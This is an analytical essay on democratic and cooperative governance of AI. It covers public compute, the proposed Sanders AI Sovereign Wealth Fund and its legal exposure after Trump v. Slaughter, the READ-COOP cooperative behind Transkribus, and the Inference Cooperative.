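Supporters of a commons want the people who depend on public compute to help govern it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, an opinion paper, draws on Ostrom's work on shared resources to envisage a federation of public computing cooperatives with clear boundaries, in which smaller bodies manage their own part of a larger system. Training fits this model well because users compete for the same processors. Inference also takes processor time, so a public body that offered a popular chatbot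 would have to ration it or keep buying machines. The paper treats inference as different because one person's use leaves no less for others, but this is true only of the model's weights, which anyone can copy.

The paper counts the AI Factories among these cooperatives, although their users cannot vote on the rules or dismiss the managers, and rejected applicants cannot take a share of the machine elsewhere. It concedes that public compute moves control over access from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. It also warns that a public body handing out access to closed models becomes a new gatekeeper, and that if developers publish weights but the public has no processors, only the owners of data centres can examine them properly. One remedy it suggests is to require users of public compute to publish their weights. Such a rule would be simple to check, but it would drive away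 companies that can pay for processors elsewhere.

There is a good case for leaving the choice to experts. They can tell whether a team's software will run on thousands of processors at once, and a mistake can waste weeks of time on a machine that cost hundreds of millions of euros. Astronomers have long used expert panels to share out telescope time. Reviewers who don't face election are also harder for a minister's favourite company to lobby. Experts can also decide faster than a citizens' assembly, which matters to a start-up that needs processors next month.

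But expertise settles only some of the questions. A specialist can judge which of two medical models is more likely to work, but whether medicine should get more computing time than industrial robots or languages with few speakers is a question of priorities, and a computer scientist's opinion on that counts for no more than a nurse's. Reviewers also come from the same field as the applicants and may favour the kind of work they do themselves. It would be sensible to let elected or randomly selected people decide how much time each purpose gets and have experts rank the projects within each. EuroHPC's ministries could do this now. In California the consortium could propose it, since its report has to recommend a process for choosing projects.

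Capture by favoured companies is a more serious danger for the gigafactories than for JUPITER. A consortium that pays for most of a site and runs it will know the site's real costs and spare capacity better than the officials who supervise it, and may also be one of the site's largest customers. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) fears that deals between states and AI companies will protect incumbents, and calls for open tenders, audit trails and no promise of rescue. He also wants companies to give something in return for public support, such as cheap computing time for universities and start-ups. He notes that India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company it has supported. The condition on rescue would be the hardest to keep, because a government that has put billions into one of five European sites will be reluctant to let it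 fail, and the consortium will know that when it renegotiates.

### Public machines, private chips

Publicly owned supercomputers still depend on private chipmakers. JUPITER, like Alps, runs on Nvidia chips, and CalCompute would almost certainly have to buy from Nvidia or one of its few competitors. SB 53 requires the consortium to describe any proposed contracts with companies in detail, so legislators would at least know which companies the state was about to depend on. *Public AI* expects this dependence to last. It advises governments to cooperate across borders and to make targeted purchases for researchers and open-source developers instead of copying the spending of the largest companies.

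Europe has already seen how a foreign government can use this dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect. Chips already installed would have kept working, but a supercomputer falls behind within about five years, and its owner then has to buy again from the same few suppliers.

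## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: a state vote in private AI companies

A government could become part owner of private AI companies instead of training its own model or buying its own supercomputer. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed this on 18 June 2026 in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. His bill would give a public fund half of every large American AI company, and a seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000 a year, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

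The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call noted in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But it is more specific than most calls for public ownership, because it sets out who would cast the public's votes, what goals they would have to pursue and who could dismiss them.

### How the state would get its half

Legally, the transfer is a one-time tax that companies pay in shares. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of every class. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out in *An End to AI Competition* that a company would have to do this even if its own rules limited the number of shares or required a shareholder vote on new ones. If the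 company later issued more shares, for example to pay staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

The tax applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 took about twice that and Apertus 1.0 about two thirds, by the estimates given earlier. Computing equipment includes semiconductors, so Nvidia, like OpenAI, would have to issue shares to the fund.

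Companies that also do other business would have to split, so that the public would not end up owning half of Amazon's grocery stores along with half of its data centres. After the split, an AI company could not lend to other businesses, share directors with them or form joint ventures with them, and no company in another line of business could own a stake in it. Read literally, that would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to give up theirs in Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, would have to ensure all this happened within 90 days. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

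### What half of the votes can do

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founder's shares with ten votes each, for a total of 2,000 votes. Under the bill, the company would issue another 1,000 ordinary shares and 100 founder's shares to the fund, which would then hold 2,000 of 4,000 votes. The fund would have the same proportion if the state took half of each class from the existing owners, giving it 1,000 of 2,000 votes. Either way, a founder who owned all the original founder's shares would fall from half of the votes to a quarter.

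With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one that every other shareholder voted against. The bill sets no voting threshold, so the commission's power would depend on each company's charter and the law of the state where the company is incorporated. The table applies the standard rules of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

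| Shareholder decision | What it takes to pass | What the commission could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | More than half of the votes present | Block it, or pass it if any other shareholder stays away |
| Contested election of directors | More votes than the rival candidates | Win every seat if any other vote goes uncast |
| Merger or change to the charter | 2,001 of all 4,000 votes | Block it, but not pass it |
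| Removal of a director before the term ends | 2,001 of all 4,000 votes | Block it, but not carry it out |

Some shareholders of a listed company always fail to vote, so the commission would usually win there. In a company with a dozen investors, all of them can vote and force a tie. The commission could also gain an outright majority by accident. If the company in the example bought back one ordinary share from a private investor, the commission would hold 2,000 of the 3,999 remaining votes.

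Sanders's office says the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". But shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, what to train it on or how long to test it. Managers decide these things, supervised by the board of directors. An evenly split board can't stop a release unless the company's rules require the board to approve it, because a motion to stop it would fail on a tie. To control what a company does with AI, the commission would need a majority of the board. Under the bill, it must elect as many directors as its shares allow, which in a listed company could well be all of them. The office's description therefore understates the commission's power over listed companies, though it overstates its power over companies with a few determined investors.

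Special classes of shares would also cause problems. At Anthropic, a trust holds a class of shares whose purpose is to elect directors. If Anthropic had to issue the same number of these shares to the fund, the trust and the commission could each block the other's choice of directors.

### Seven commissioners and five goals

The president would appoint the seven members of the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, with the Senate's approval, from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate majority leader would provide the lists for the chair and for the members who represent labour, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would provide the lists for the vice-chair, a member with experience of managing public funds and a privacy expert. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

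Both leaders who write the lists normally come from the majority in their chamber, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. They would have to consult a senior member of the other party about five of the seats, but not about the chair or vice-chair. The party limit doesn't guarantee the opposition three seats, since independents could fill them. The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the AI seat as one for safety expertise. The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former AI company executive could take the seat after two years away from the industry.

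The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill doesn't rank these goals. If a company wanted to replace 5,000 support staff with chatbots, a commissioner could oppose the plan citing worker welfare or support it citing solvency. An agent with five unranked goals can justify almost any decision, which makes it hard for the principal to tell poor judgement from disloyalty. The courts would not be much help, because the bill protects the fund's directors from lawsuits over anything they do to advance the goals, even at the company's expense.

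The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but voters would see much less of what happens on company boards, where most decisions about AI would be made or blocked. The commission would also have to report annually on the conduct of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. Another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so on a literal reading the annual report would cover nobody. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it by requiring reports on the directors the commission selects. Even then, the reports would exclude confidential company information.

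Citizens would influence a company's managers only indirectly, through elections for president and Congress, then through the commissioners and the directors. They couldn't propose a policy to the commission or sell their share of the fund in protest. Nor would the commission depend on them for money, because the fund would pay its costs. If a director chosen by the commission sided with the managers, the commission would normally have to wait until the next election of directors to replace him, because it would be one vote short of removing him earlier.

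### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words in 1914 to protect FTC members. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without accusing them of any of these. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued over her dismissal.

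On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that officials who exercise this power for him answer to him only if he can dismiss them at will. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects that the president can now dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

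The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while she fights her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority cited a tradition of keeping central banking out of politics that goes back to the first national banks. The ruling is provisional. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that the president can try again if he first gives Cook notice and a chance to respond. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

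No court has ruled on a commission like the one Sanders proposes, so whether a president could dismiss its members at will can only be inferred. The commission's lawyers could reasonably argue that he could not, because it would vote shares, as any pension fund does, and would not make binding rules, decide cases or sue anyone. The Court accepted in *Slaughter* that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), reads this as a sign that agencies with more limited functions may be treated differently.

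The opposing argument seems stronger. According to the Court, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The commission would sit inside the Treasury, vote shares that companies had issued under legal compulsion, and appoint directors who could put public goals ahead of the company's interests without fear of a lawsuit. No pension fund has such powers. The exception for the Federal Reserve would probably not protect the commissioners. The federal government owned shares in the Second Bank of the United States, and the president appointed five of its 25 directors, but the Court based the exception on these banks' role in monetary policy. There is no comparable tradition for AI companies. A president could therefore probably dismiss the commissioners at will.

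The commission would probably survive such a ruling, because in earlier cases the Court struck out the invalid protection and left the rest of the agency in place. The commission would keep its votes in every large AI company but lose its independence from the White House. The president would still need Congress's lists and the Senate's approval to replace the people he dismissed. But he could dismiss the three members from outside his party and leave their seats empty. The other four could carry on, since the bill doesn't say how many members must be present. Something similar happened at the FTC, where the two dismissals left only Republicans. The FTC would also decide how strictly to enforce the break-up of companies like Amazon.

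Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, considers this kind of control democratic. He argued that if officials answer to the president, voters know whom to blame and vote out when things go wrong. This is a serious point here, because the chain of delegation is long and few voters could name a single commissioner. But the argument depends on voters being able to judge the president fairly at the next election. A president who controlled half of the votes in the companies whose chatbots answer people's questions about politics would have an unusual opportunity to influence that judgement.

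Congress could make such control harder without protecting members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency can act. If five of the commission's seven members had to agree, the president's party could not act alone, and dismissing the other three would leave too few members to vote the fund's shares. The drawback is that a deadlock would benefit the companies' current directors, who would carry on without their largest shareholder's vote, whereas a deadlocked regulator's existing rules still apply.

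### Owning the companies and policing them

The state already regulates AI companies, taxes them and buys their services. If it owned half of their shares, it would also gain whenever their value rose. If Congress considered a law requiring six months of testing before each release, and investors responded by valuing AI companies 10% lower, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but voters would notice the smaller payment, and legislators would have a new reason to hesitate over safety laws, even before the state came to rely on AI for income.

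The payments would also put pressure on the commission. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion at the estimated size, but not in a way that forces the fund to sell shares. If the money came from company dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private investors would receive the other half. A commissioner who wanted to satisfy Congress would have to favour products that make money soon over research or long testing.

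A private investor in one AI company loses money when customers move to a competitor, but the fund would lose little because it would own half of both companies. It could therefore support a joint slowdown that no company could risk alone. This is close to what Sanders wants when he says Americans must be able to "slow it down". But his bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission made five developers delay their models by six months, any of them could argue that it had broken this rule. The rule is useful because a common owner could just as easily coordinate higher prices. Congress could solve the problem with a narrow exception for safety.

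Libertarian critics object to the whole design. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that Sanders undersold the bill, because it would create an entirely new regulatory regime for the technology industry as well as a fund. The bill's structure supports this view, because a state that wanted only the money would not need to choose directors or free them from their ordinary duties to the company.

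Sanders's main argument for the bill is that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and mostly did not ask or pay the people who produced it. This argument supports sharing the proceeds more than sharing the votes. It would also justify payments to people outside the United States, who produced much of this knowledge but would receive nothing under the bill. The better argument for votes is that directors find out about problems early. If a new model behaved dangerously in internal tests, a director chosen by the commission could hear about it at the next board meeting and argue against the release. A regulator might learn of it only from a company report or after an accident.

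### A small stake without votes

Governments can also own part of a company and leave the decisions to others. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If the company in the earlier example gave the state a tenth of its equity in non-voting shares, the founder's share of the votes would not change.

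Part of the industry supports giving the public a financial stake. A company gives up much less by sharing its profits than by sharing control of its board. The bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a fund that gives every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" as support for giving Americans "a seat at the table", but the quoted sentence doesn't mention votes or seats. Anthropic's proposal, also quoted in the bill, goes somewhat further and describes using a fund to "shape the sector's behavior".

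Schneier's plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic would end the ties between public and private shareholders, but after *Slaughter* the president could very likely fire the heads of the new agencies at will. A non-voting stake avoids this danger because it gives the president no votes to control. Holding a tenth of the shares instead of half would also weaken the state's conflict of interest, since it would lose only a fifth as much when a safety law lowered their value. The public would then have to control AI through legislation, and would have no director on the board when a company decided to release a model.

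## Transkribus: an AI service owned by the archives and libraries that use it

READ-COOP, a customer-owned cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, a service that reads historical handwriting. It belongs to archives, libraries, universities, some businesses and about a hundred individuals. Users of a customer-owned cooperative elect the board themselves, whereas the commission that Sanders proposes would vote shares on behalf of people who never chose to deal with the companies.

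Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) report in *The artificial intelligence cooperative* that they searched for a year and found no registered cooperative other than READ-COOP that develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. Their article is the fullest account of READ-COOP, but most of them have helped to run the cooperative, so the account warrants some caution.

### Teaching a computer to read a clerk's hand

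Suppose a historian has photographed 5,000 pages of 17th-century court records. She uploads them to Transkribus, which finds the lines of writing and turns each line into text. If none of the ready-made models can read the clerk's handwriting, she can train her own. She corrects the text of some pages, and the software adjusts a model until its output comes close to her corrections. She then runs the model on the remaining pages and can share it with other users. In October 2024 the platform offered 230 shared models.

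READ-COOP also uses people's transcriptions to train larger models. Dutch Demeter, released in February 2024, was trained on 18 million words supplied by members such as Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch National Archives.

The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. If a model reads "archive" as "archeve", the error rate is one in seven, or 14%. Terras and colleagues give an average of 5% for handwriting. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would need 100 corrections, so the text is good enough for searching a collection but not for publishing it.

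The true error rate for a new document is probably higher. Thibault Clérice of the French research institute Inria, who reviewed the article, pointed out that Transkribus reports scores from the pages its developers use to check progress during training. A stricter test would score the model on pages that weren't used to build it.

### From an EU grant to a cooperative

The European Union paid €10.6 million for the research behind Transkribus. The Polytechnic University of Valencia led a first project from 2013 to 2015, and the University of Innsbruck led a larger one, called READ, from 2016 to 2019.

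Accounts differ on who developed the service. Co-op News' *Co-op Congress* credits the University of Edinburgh, while the University of Innsbruck's *Transkribus becomes European cooperative society* credits Innsbruck, working with research groups across Europe. Innsbruck has the better claim because its staff built the original program and led the larger project. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, credits teams in Valencia and Rostock with the breakthrough in reading handwriting. Edinburgh's connection is mainly through Melissa Terras, a professor there who worked on both projects and sat on the cooperative's first board.

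By the end of READ, users had also trained more than 2,000 models on data that CORDIS values at €2–3 million.

The grant ran out on 30 June 2019, and the founders set up READ-COOP the next day. Günter Mühlberger, who led READ, had suggested a cooperative in the 2015 grant application. He liked that members can sell their shares only at face value, so nobody can speculate on them.

The cooperative had 55 members at its annual meeting in 2020 and 255 in 2025. Its staff grew from three people at the end of 2020 to 35 at the end of 2023. Cuts in early 2024 lowered staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover, and that October it had 36 employees, equivalent to about 21 full-time posts. If a full-time post cost €60,000 a year, turnover would have been about €1.8 million. Annual membership fees could have supplied at most €38,000 of that. Most of the cooperative's income comes from large contracts and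 from credits, which users buy to have pages processed.

### One member, one to five votes

READ-COOP is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form that lets people and organisations from several EU countries own a cooperative together. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003), which created this form, requires a general assembly of the members and a board to manage the business. Each member normally has one vote, as is usual in cooperatives. Where national law allows, a cooperative can give members up to five votes for taking a larger part in its activities, but not for contributing more capital.

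READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022) depart from this principle. An individual has one vote, but an institution has one vote for every four shares, up to a maximum of five votes. A share costs €250, so an institution can in effect buy extra votes for €1,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with the regulation, although the Austrian authorities registered the cooperative. The cap limits the harm, because a national library with 1,000 shares has no more votes than a university with 20.

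The assembly elects a board of two to five directors for up to three years and can dismiss them by a simple majority. Any member can nominate candidates. Members with a tenth of the votes can call an extra meeting or put an item on the agenda. These powers give members much more control over the operators than Swiss voters have over the developers of Apertus. The board appoints the managers, who can sit on the board but cannot chair it.

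If the cooperative makes a surplus, it must first put at least 15% into a reserve until the reserve reaches €30,000. The board can then propose a refund to members, for example in proportion to how much business each has done with the cooperative. The rest stays in the company. Shares earn no interest, and READ-COOP promises in *A cooperative to unlock our written past* to reinvest every profit.

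Members who leave get back what they paid for their shares, less their part of any losses, but have no claim on the reserves. They can export their images and transcriptions in open formats at any time, but not the models, even those they trained on their own documents. An archive that left would therefore have to use its transcriptions to train a new model elsewhere.

Terras and colleagues write that an outside company could not buy the cooperative unless every co-owner agreed. The statutes offer less protection, because three quarters of the votes cast are enough to dissolve the cooperative or change its legal form. Members with half of all votes must be present, but if too few come, a second meeting can decide however many attend. In 2025, 41% of the votes were present at the annual meeting. With the same turnout at a second meeting, members with 31% of all votes could take either step,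 unless the law set further conditions.

### Prices, data and a misspelt name

Transkribus was largely free to use until October 2020, when READ-COOP began to charge for credits. In January 2024 it replaced 500 one-time free credits with 100 free credits a month. Andy Stauder, then managing director, said that the cooperative ran an information campaign about changing its prices and took members' feedback "to heart". But the statutes do not list the price of credits among the matters for the assembly. Consulting members in this way is only level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose.

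Under the 2022 statutes, members must approve their own annual fee. READ-COOP charged institutions €250 a year in 2024 and now charges €500, so the assembly must have voted for the increase. Members can also vote on the general principles of business policy, which gives them indirect influence over the price of credits.

The statutes themselves had changed only once by 2022. The assembly had voted unanimously to correct the misspelt name of a founding member.

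The lack of recorded conflict could mean that members are content or that they pay little attention. Only four members had left by October 2024, which suggests they are content. But the share of members at the annual meeting fell from 62% in 2020 to 29% in 2025, even though the number present rose from 34 to 75. In a 2023 survey by Terras and colleagues, only three of 34 respondents said they had joined to influence the cooperative's direction, while seven named the discount. Nine did not know how it planned to reinvest its profits. The respondents were mostly early and active members, so the others probably know less.

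Data is more contentious than prices. READ-COOP tells users that their private transcriptions may help train models that others use, and it names contributors only where they have agreed to work on a model together. Clérice asked how this differs from OpenAI, which also improves its products with users' data and keeps the results closed. Several surveyed members were unhappy that the code and training data are not public. Terras and colleagues answer that a large AI company could copy anything the cooperative published and offer the same service, and that members have a say in how the technology develops.

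That second answer is a good one for members, but not for the many users who aren't members. An archive that dislikes the policy can force the assembly to discuss it if it and its allies hold a tenth of the votes, which no customer of OpenAI can do. Users who aren't members can contact the help desk, but they can't attend members' meetings.

### Hansmann's theory of ownership

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered an explanation of why customers own some companies and investors own others. Any group that deals with a company, such as its investors, workers, suppliers or customers, could own it. The groups that don't own it have to protect themselves through contracts, which is hard if the company has a monopoly, for example, or can hide poor quality. Owners don't need this protection, but they have to supervise the managers, make decisions together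 and bear the risk of losses.

When a group owns a company, it avoids the cost of dealing with the company as an outsider but takes on the cost of owning it. The total cost for all groups is therefore lowest when the owner is the group for which the saving minus the added cost is largest. Hansmann considered the cost of making decisions together especially important. It is low when the owners want much the same thing, which helps explain why many farmers' cooperatives sell a single crop.

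M is high for archives. An archive that has spent two years training models it can't take elsewhere is vulnerable to price increases, and it needs a supplier that will still exist in 20 years. An investor who bought Transkribus could use that dependence to raise prices without ensuring that the service lasts.

O is fairly low, because almost every member wants fewer errors, lower prices per page and a service that lasts. Edinburgh Innovations, the University of Edinburgh's commercialisation service, notes that the interests of archivists, scholars, computer scientists and the public overlap. When an archive in Amsterdam supplies transcriptions to improve a Dutch model, other readers of Dutch records benefit at no loss to the archive.

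Members agree less about how to divide the costs. A national archive with ten million pages would like discounts for large orders, while a family historian would prefer more free credits. READ-COOP's members also include companies that use Transkribus to digitise documents for clients. One academic in the survey complained that large projects that involve repeated rounds of training cost too much. Another member asked whether the cooperative put national archives first, or small museums and private users.

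Hansmann's theory suggests such questions are hard to settle by vote. READ-COOP largely avoids them by letting its managers set the price of credits and giving every member the same 10% discount. This arrangement may well be sensible, but it also suits the managers, who keep control of the decision that most affects members' budgets.

### Why a general chatbot would be harder

A cooperative of chatbot users would have far more to disagree about. Suppose it can afford one major improvement this year and has three equally large groups of members. Programmers rank coding first, handling of long documents second and speech third. Lawyers rank documents first, speech second and coding third. People who mostly speak to the chatbot rank speech first, coding second and documents third.

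Two of the three groups prefer coding to documents, two prefer documents to speech, and two prefer speech to coding. Whatever the members choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result, so whoever sets the agenda, normally the managers, can choose the winner. The members would then lose much of their influence, even though they kept their formal power.

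A real chatbot has millions of users, who disagree about politics, privacy and what it should refuse to do. M is also lower than for archives, because someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another within minutes. M could rise if chatbots came to hold years of personal history that users could not take with them. For now, Hansmann's theory favours cooperatives for narrower groups, such as hospitals that need software to read the same kinds of scan.

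### Half a million users and 255 members

Transkribus has about half a million users, according to Co-op News, or roughly 2,000 for every member. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap in representation, because many users may have tried the service only once, and others work for universities or archives that are members. Individuals can also join by buying a €250 share and paying €62.50 a year. Still, the cooperative gives control to the small fraction of users who care enough to pay for membership.

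Cooperative ownership gives no control to the people whose records Transkribus transcribes. Most, but not all, of them are long dead. The Gates Foundation has paid READ-COOP to transcribe Nigerian healthcare records, and the patients have no vote on how the cooperative handles their records.

The cooperative also began with technology that its members had not paid for. If the 255 members of 2025 had covered the €10.6 million of EU funding themselves, each would have paid about €42,000 instead of €250 for a share. New cooperatives, including worker-owned ones, usually have to raise their capital without such help. Terras told a British cooperative congress that others could copy the model if they had similar development money, a committed community, a large market and volunteer labour. READ-COOP also used the university's offices and computers in its first months, and in October 2024 three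 of its five directors worked without a salary.

Terras and colleagues want research funders to give priority to cooperatives when publicly funded projects become companies. The case is strong when a project already has loyal users, because the public has already paid for the research and a cooperative lets the people who need the result own it. But taxpayers who are not members of READ-COOP get only a few free credits, and the core Transkribus software remains closed. Apertus, by contrast, is free for anyone to copy. A funder could require a new cooperative to publish whatever the grant had paid for and let it earn its income from running the service. READ-COOP's managers would object that a richer company could then undercut them.

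They may face such competition in any case, since general-purpose AI models can now read handwriting too. Terras and colleagues judged that Transkribus was still ahead in late 2024 but acknowledged the threat, and general models have improved quickly since. If READ-COOP needed a much larger model to keep up, it could not easily raise the money from investors, because investors who do not use the service can hold at most a quarter of the votes and earn no interest on their shares. It would have to borrow, win another grant or ask its members for money. If each of the 255 members bought another 20 shares, they would raise about €1.3 million, an eighth of what the EU paid for the original research.

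## The Inference Cooperative: members who jointly buy access to AI models

The Inference Cooperative is an online group whose members pay monthly dues, which it spends on access to AI models built by other organisations. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder who has advised many new cooperatives, started it in September 2026. Unlike READ-COOP, which trains its own models on its members' documents, the Inference Cooperative does not train models.

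### Why inference is easier to share than training

A developer has to pay to train a model before anyone can use it, and training costs the same however many people use the model. Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, calls inference, or running the trained model, a commodity whose cost is proportional to use, which is why he thought a cooperative could provide it without much capital.

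Training the larger version of Apertus 1.0 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the earlier estimate. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer (roughly 750 words) from this 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training therefore used as much computation as 45 billion such answers. If 50 people each asked 20 questions a day, they would need more than 120,000 years to ask that many.

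The cost rises smoothly with use only for buyers who pay by the token. A group that ran the model itself would pay for its processors around the clock, even when nobody was using them. At $2 an hour each, renting four high-end processors, the number used in the instructions for Apertus, would cost about $5,800 a month. The Inference Cooperative buys from commercial hosts, which spread this cost by serving many customers on the same machines.

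Individuals can buy from these providers too, so the cooperative has to offer something more. Schneider spent the summer of 2026 trying different providers from a small computer in his home office. Some ran on renewable energy and some offered strong privacy, but no single provider offered everything he wanted, and combining several took a lot of work. A cooperative can do that work once for all its members.

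### From the founder's charter to the members'

In late September Schneider registered the web address inference.coop. The .coop registry checks that applicants are cooperatives or are trying to become one. The chat app was the cheap part of the project. Schneider had a basic version running within a day or two, built from open-source programs that an AI agent called InferenceBot helped to connect. He writes that this was all it took "to replicate the app of a trillion-dollar company".

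The first charter gave Schneider all the power and required this to change at 50 members. The cooperative reached that number in about a month and agreed on a second charter, which lets members adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. Many founders promise to share control eventually, and a fixed number makes it harder to delay. Still, Schneider could presumably have rewritten the first charter before membership reached 50, so the early members had to rely on his word and on their freedom to cancel.

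Members now decide some fairly technical matters. On 25 November 2026 they approved the remit of a working group on computing infrastructure, which any member can join. The remit, described in the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*, requires members' approval for any change to that infrastructure. For these decisions the cooperative is close to level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' proposed scale, because a vote is required whether or not the manager asks for one. The group proceeds with a proposal only by consensus, which protects minorities but also favours the existing suppliers.

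Legally, the cooperative depends on Metagov, a nonprofit that studies online governance and acts as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor typically receives a project's money and signs contracts for it. Schneider co-leads Metagov, so if the members voted to dismiss him and he resisted, they would have to rely on an organisation he helps run to respect their vote. Paying dues does not by itself give members a legal right to vote. In New Hampshire, for example, members of a nonprofit have only the voting rights that its articles or bylaws give them, according to New Hampshire Business Review's *Nonprofit “Members” In New Hampshire* (2026). The cooperative members' rights would depend on what Metagov has agreed to and on the law of Metagov's state.

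Sponsorship also protects members because American charities may not pay out their profits to private owners. This makes it hard for anyone to build up the cooperative with volunteers' help and then sell it for personal gain. Unlike members of READ-COOP, who own shares in their company, members of the Inference Cooperative have a vote and a subscription.

A new manager would also need the passwords. The cooperative runs four AI agents, each with a defined job and limited access. Its *Agentic systems* specifies that a person holds "root" access, meaning full control of the server. If the members voted to switch off an agent or replace the manager, whoever had root access would have to carry out the decision.

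### Dues of $550 and credit of $750

According to the Inference Cooperative's website, members choose how much to pay, starting at $5 a month, and many pay $15. Whatever they pay, they get a vote and $15 of monthly credit to spend on the chat service or on connecting their own programs to the models. Anyone who needs more can buy extra credit, which never expires.

Suppose the cooperative has 50 members, of whom 20 pay $5 and 30 pay $15. It collects $550 a month and promises credit worth $750. In the table, the cooperative is assumed to pay a dollar for each dollar of credit members use and to have no other expenses.

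| How members use their credit | Monthly dues | Cost of answers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses all of it | $550 | $750 | −$200 |
| Everyone uses 60% | $550 | $450 | +$100 |
| Those paying $5 use all of it, the others half | $550 | $525 | +$25 |
| As in the previous row, plus ten new members who pay $5 and use all of it | $600 | $675 | −$75 |

This hypothetical group breaks even when its members use 73% of their credit. Payment fees and the cost of the cooperative's own server would lower that figure. Gyms similarly depend on their members not all coming at once.

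Growth can make the problem worse, as the last row shows. A programmer who would otherwise spend $15 a month on the same models saves $10 by joining at the lowest rate, and the cooperative loses that $10. Members who pay more could make up the difference, but if everyone used all their credit, it would take 40 additional members paying $20 each to close the $200 gap. The cooperative could also earn money on extra credit, but if it kept ten cents of every dollar, it would have to sell $2,000 worth a month to cover the same amount.

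A simpler solution would be to cut the allowance to $11, which $550 would cover even if everyone used all of it. But then 30 of the 50 members would pay $15 for $11 worth of answers, and they have enough votes to block the change. In Hansmann's theory, this sort of conflict over costs makes shared ownership expensive. They might accept the cut anyway, since they already choose to pay three times the minimum for the same benefits. According to the website, the scale will have to change as usage grows, and the members will decide how.

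With more members, the cooperative could eventually run a model independently. At average dues of $11, about 530 members could pay for the four rented processors in the earlier example, if the cooperative had no other expenses. The working group's tasks already include maintaining machines that the cooperative owns. Members could also pool their home computers. Graze describes an experiment of this kind called co/core, but its developers warn against trusting it with confidential work.

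### Control of inference and control of training

Members of the Inference Cooperative can decide which models to offer, which companies host them and how much to charge for access. Their choice of host also affects energy use and privacy. Some hosts run entirely on renewable power, while others process questions in encrypted enclaves, sealed parts of a computer's memory that are meant to be unreadable even to its operators. Schneider presents maximal privacy and maximal green energy as alternatives, so a member who cares about both may have to compromise.

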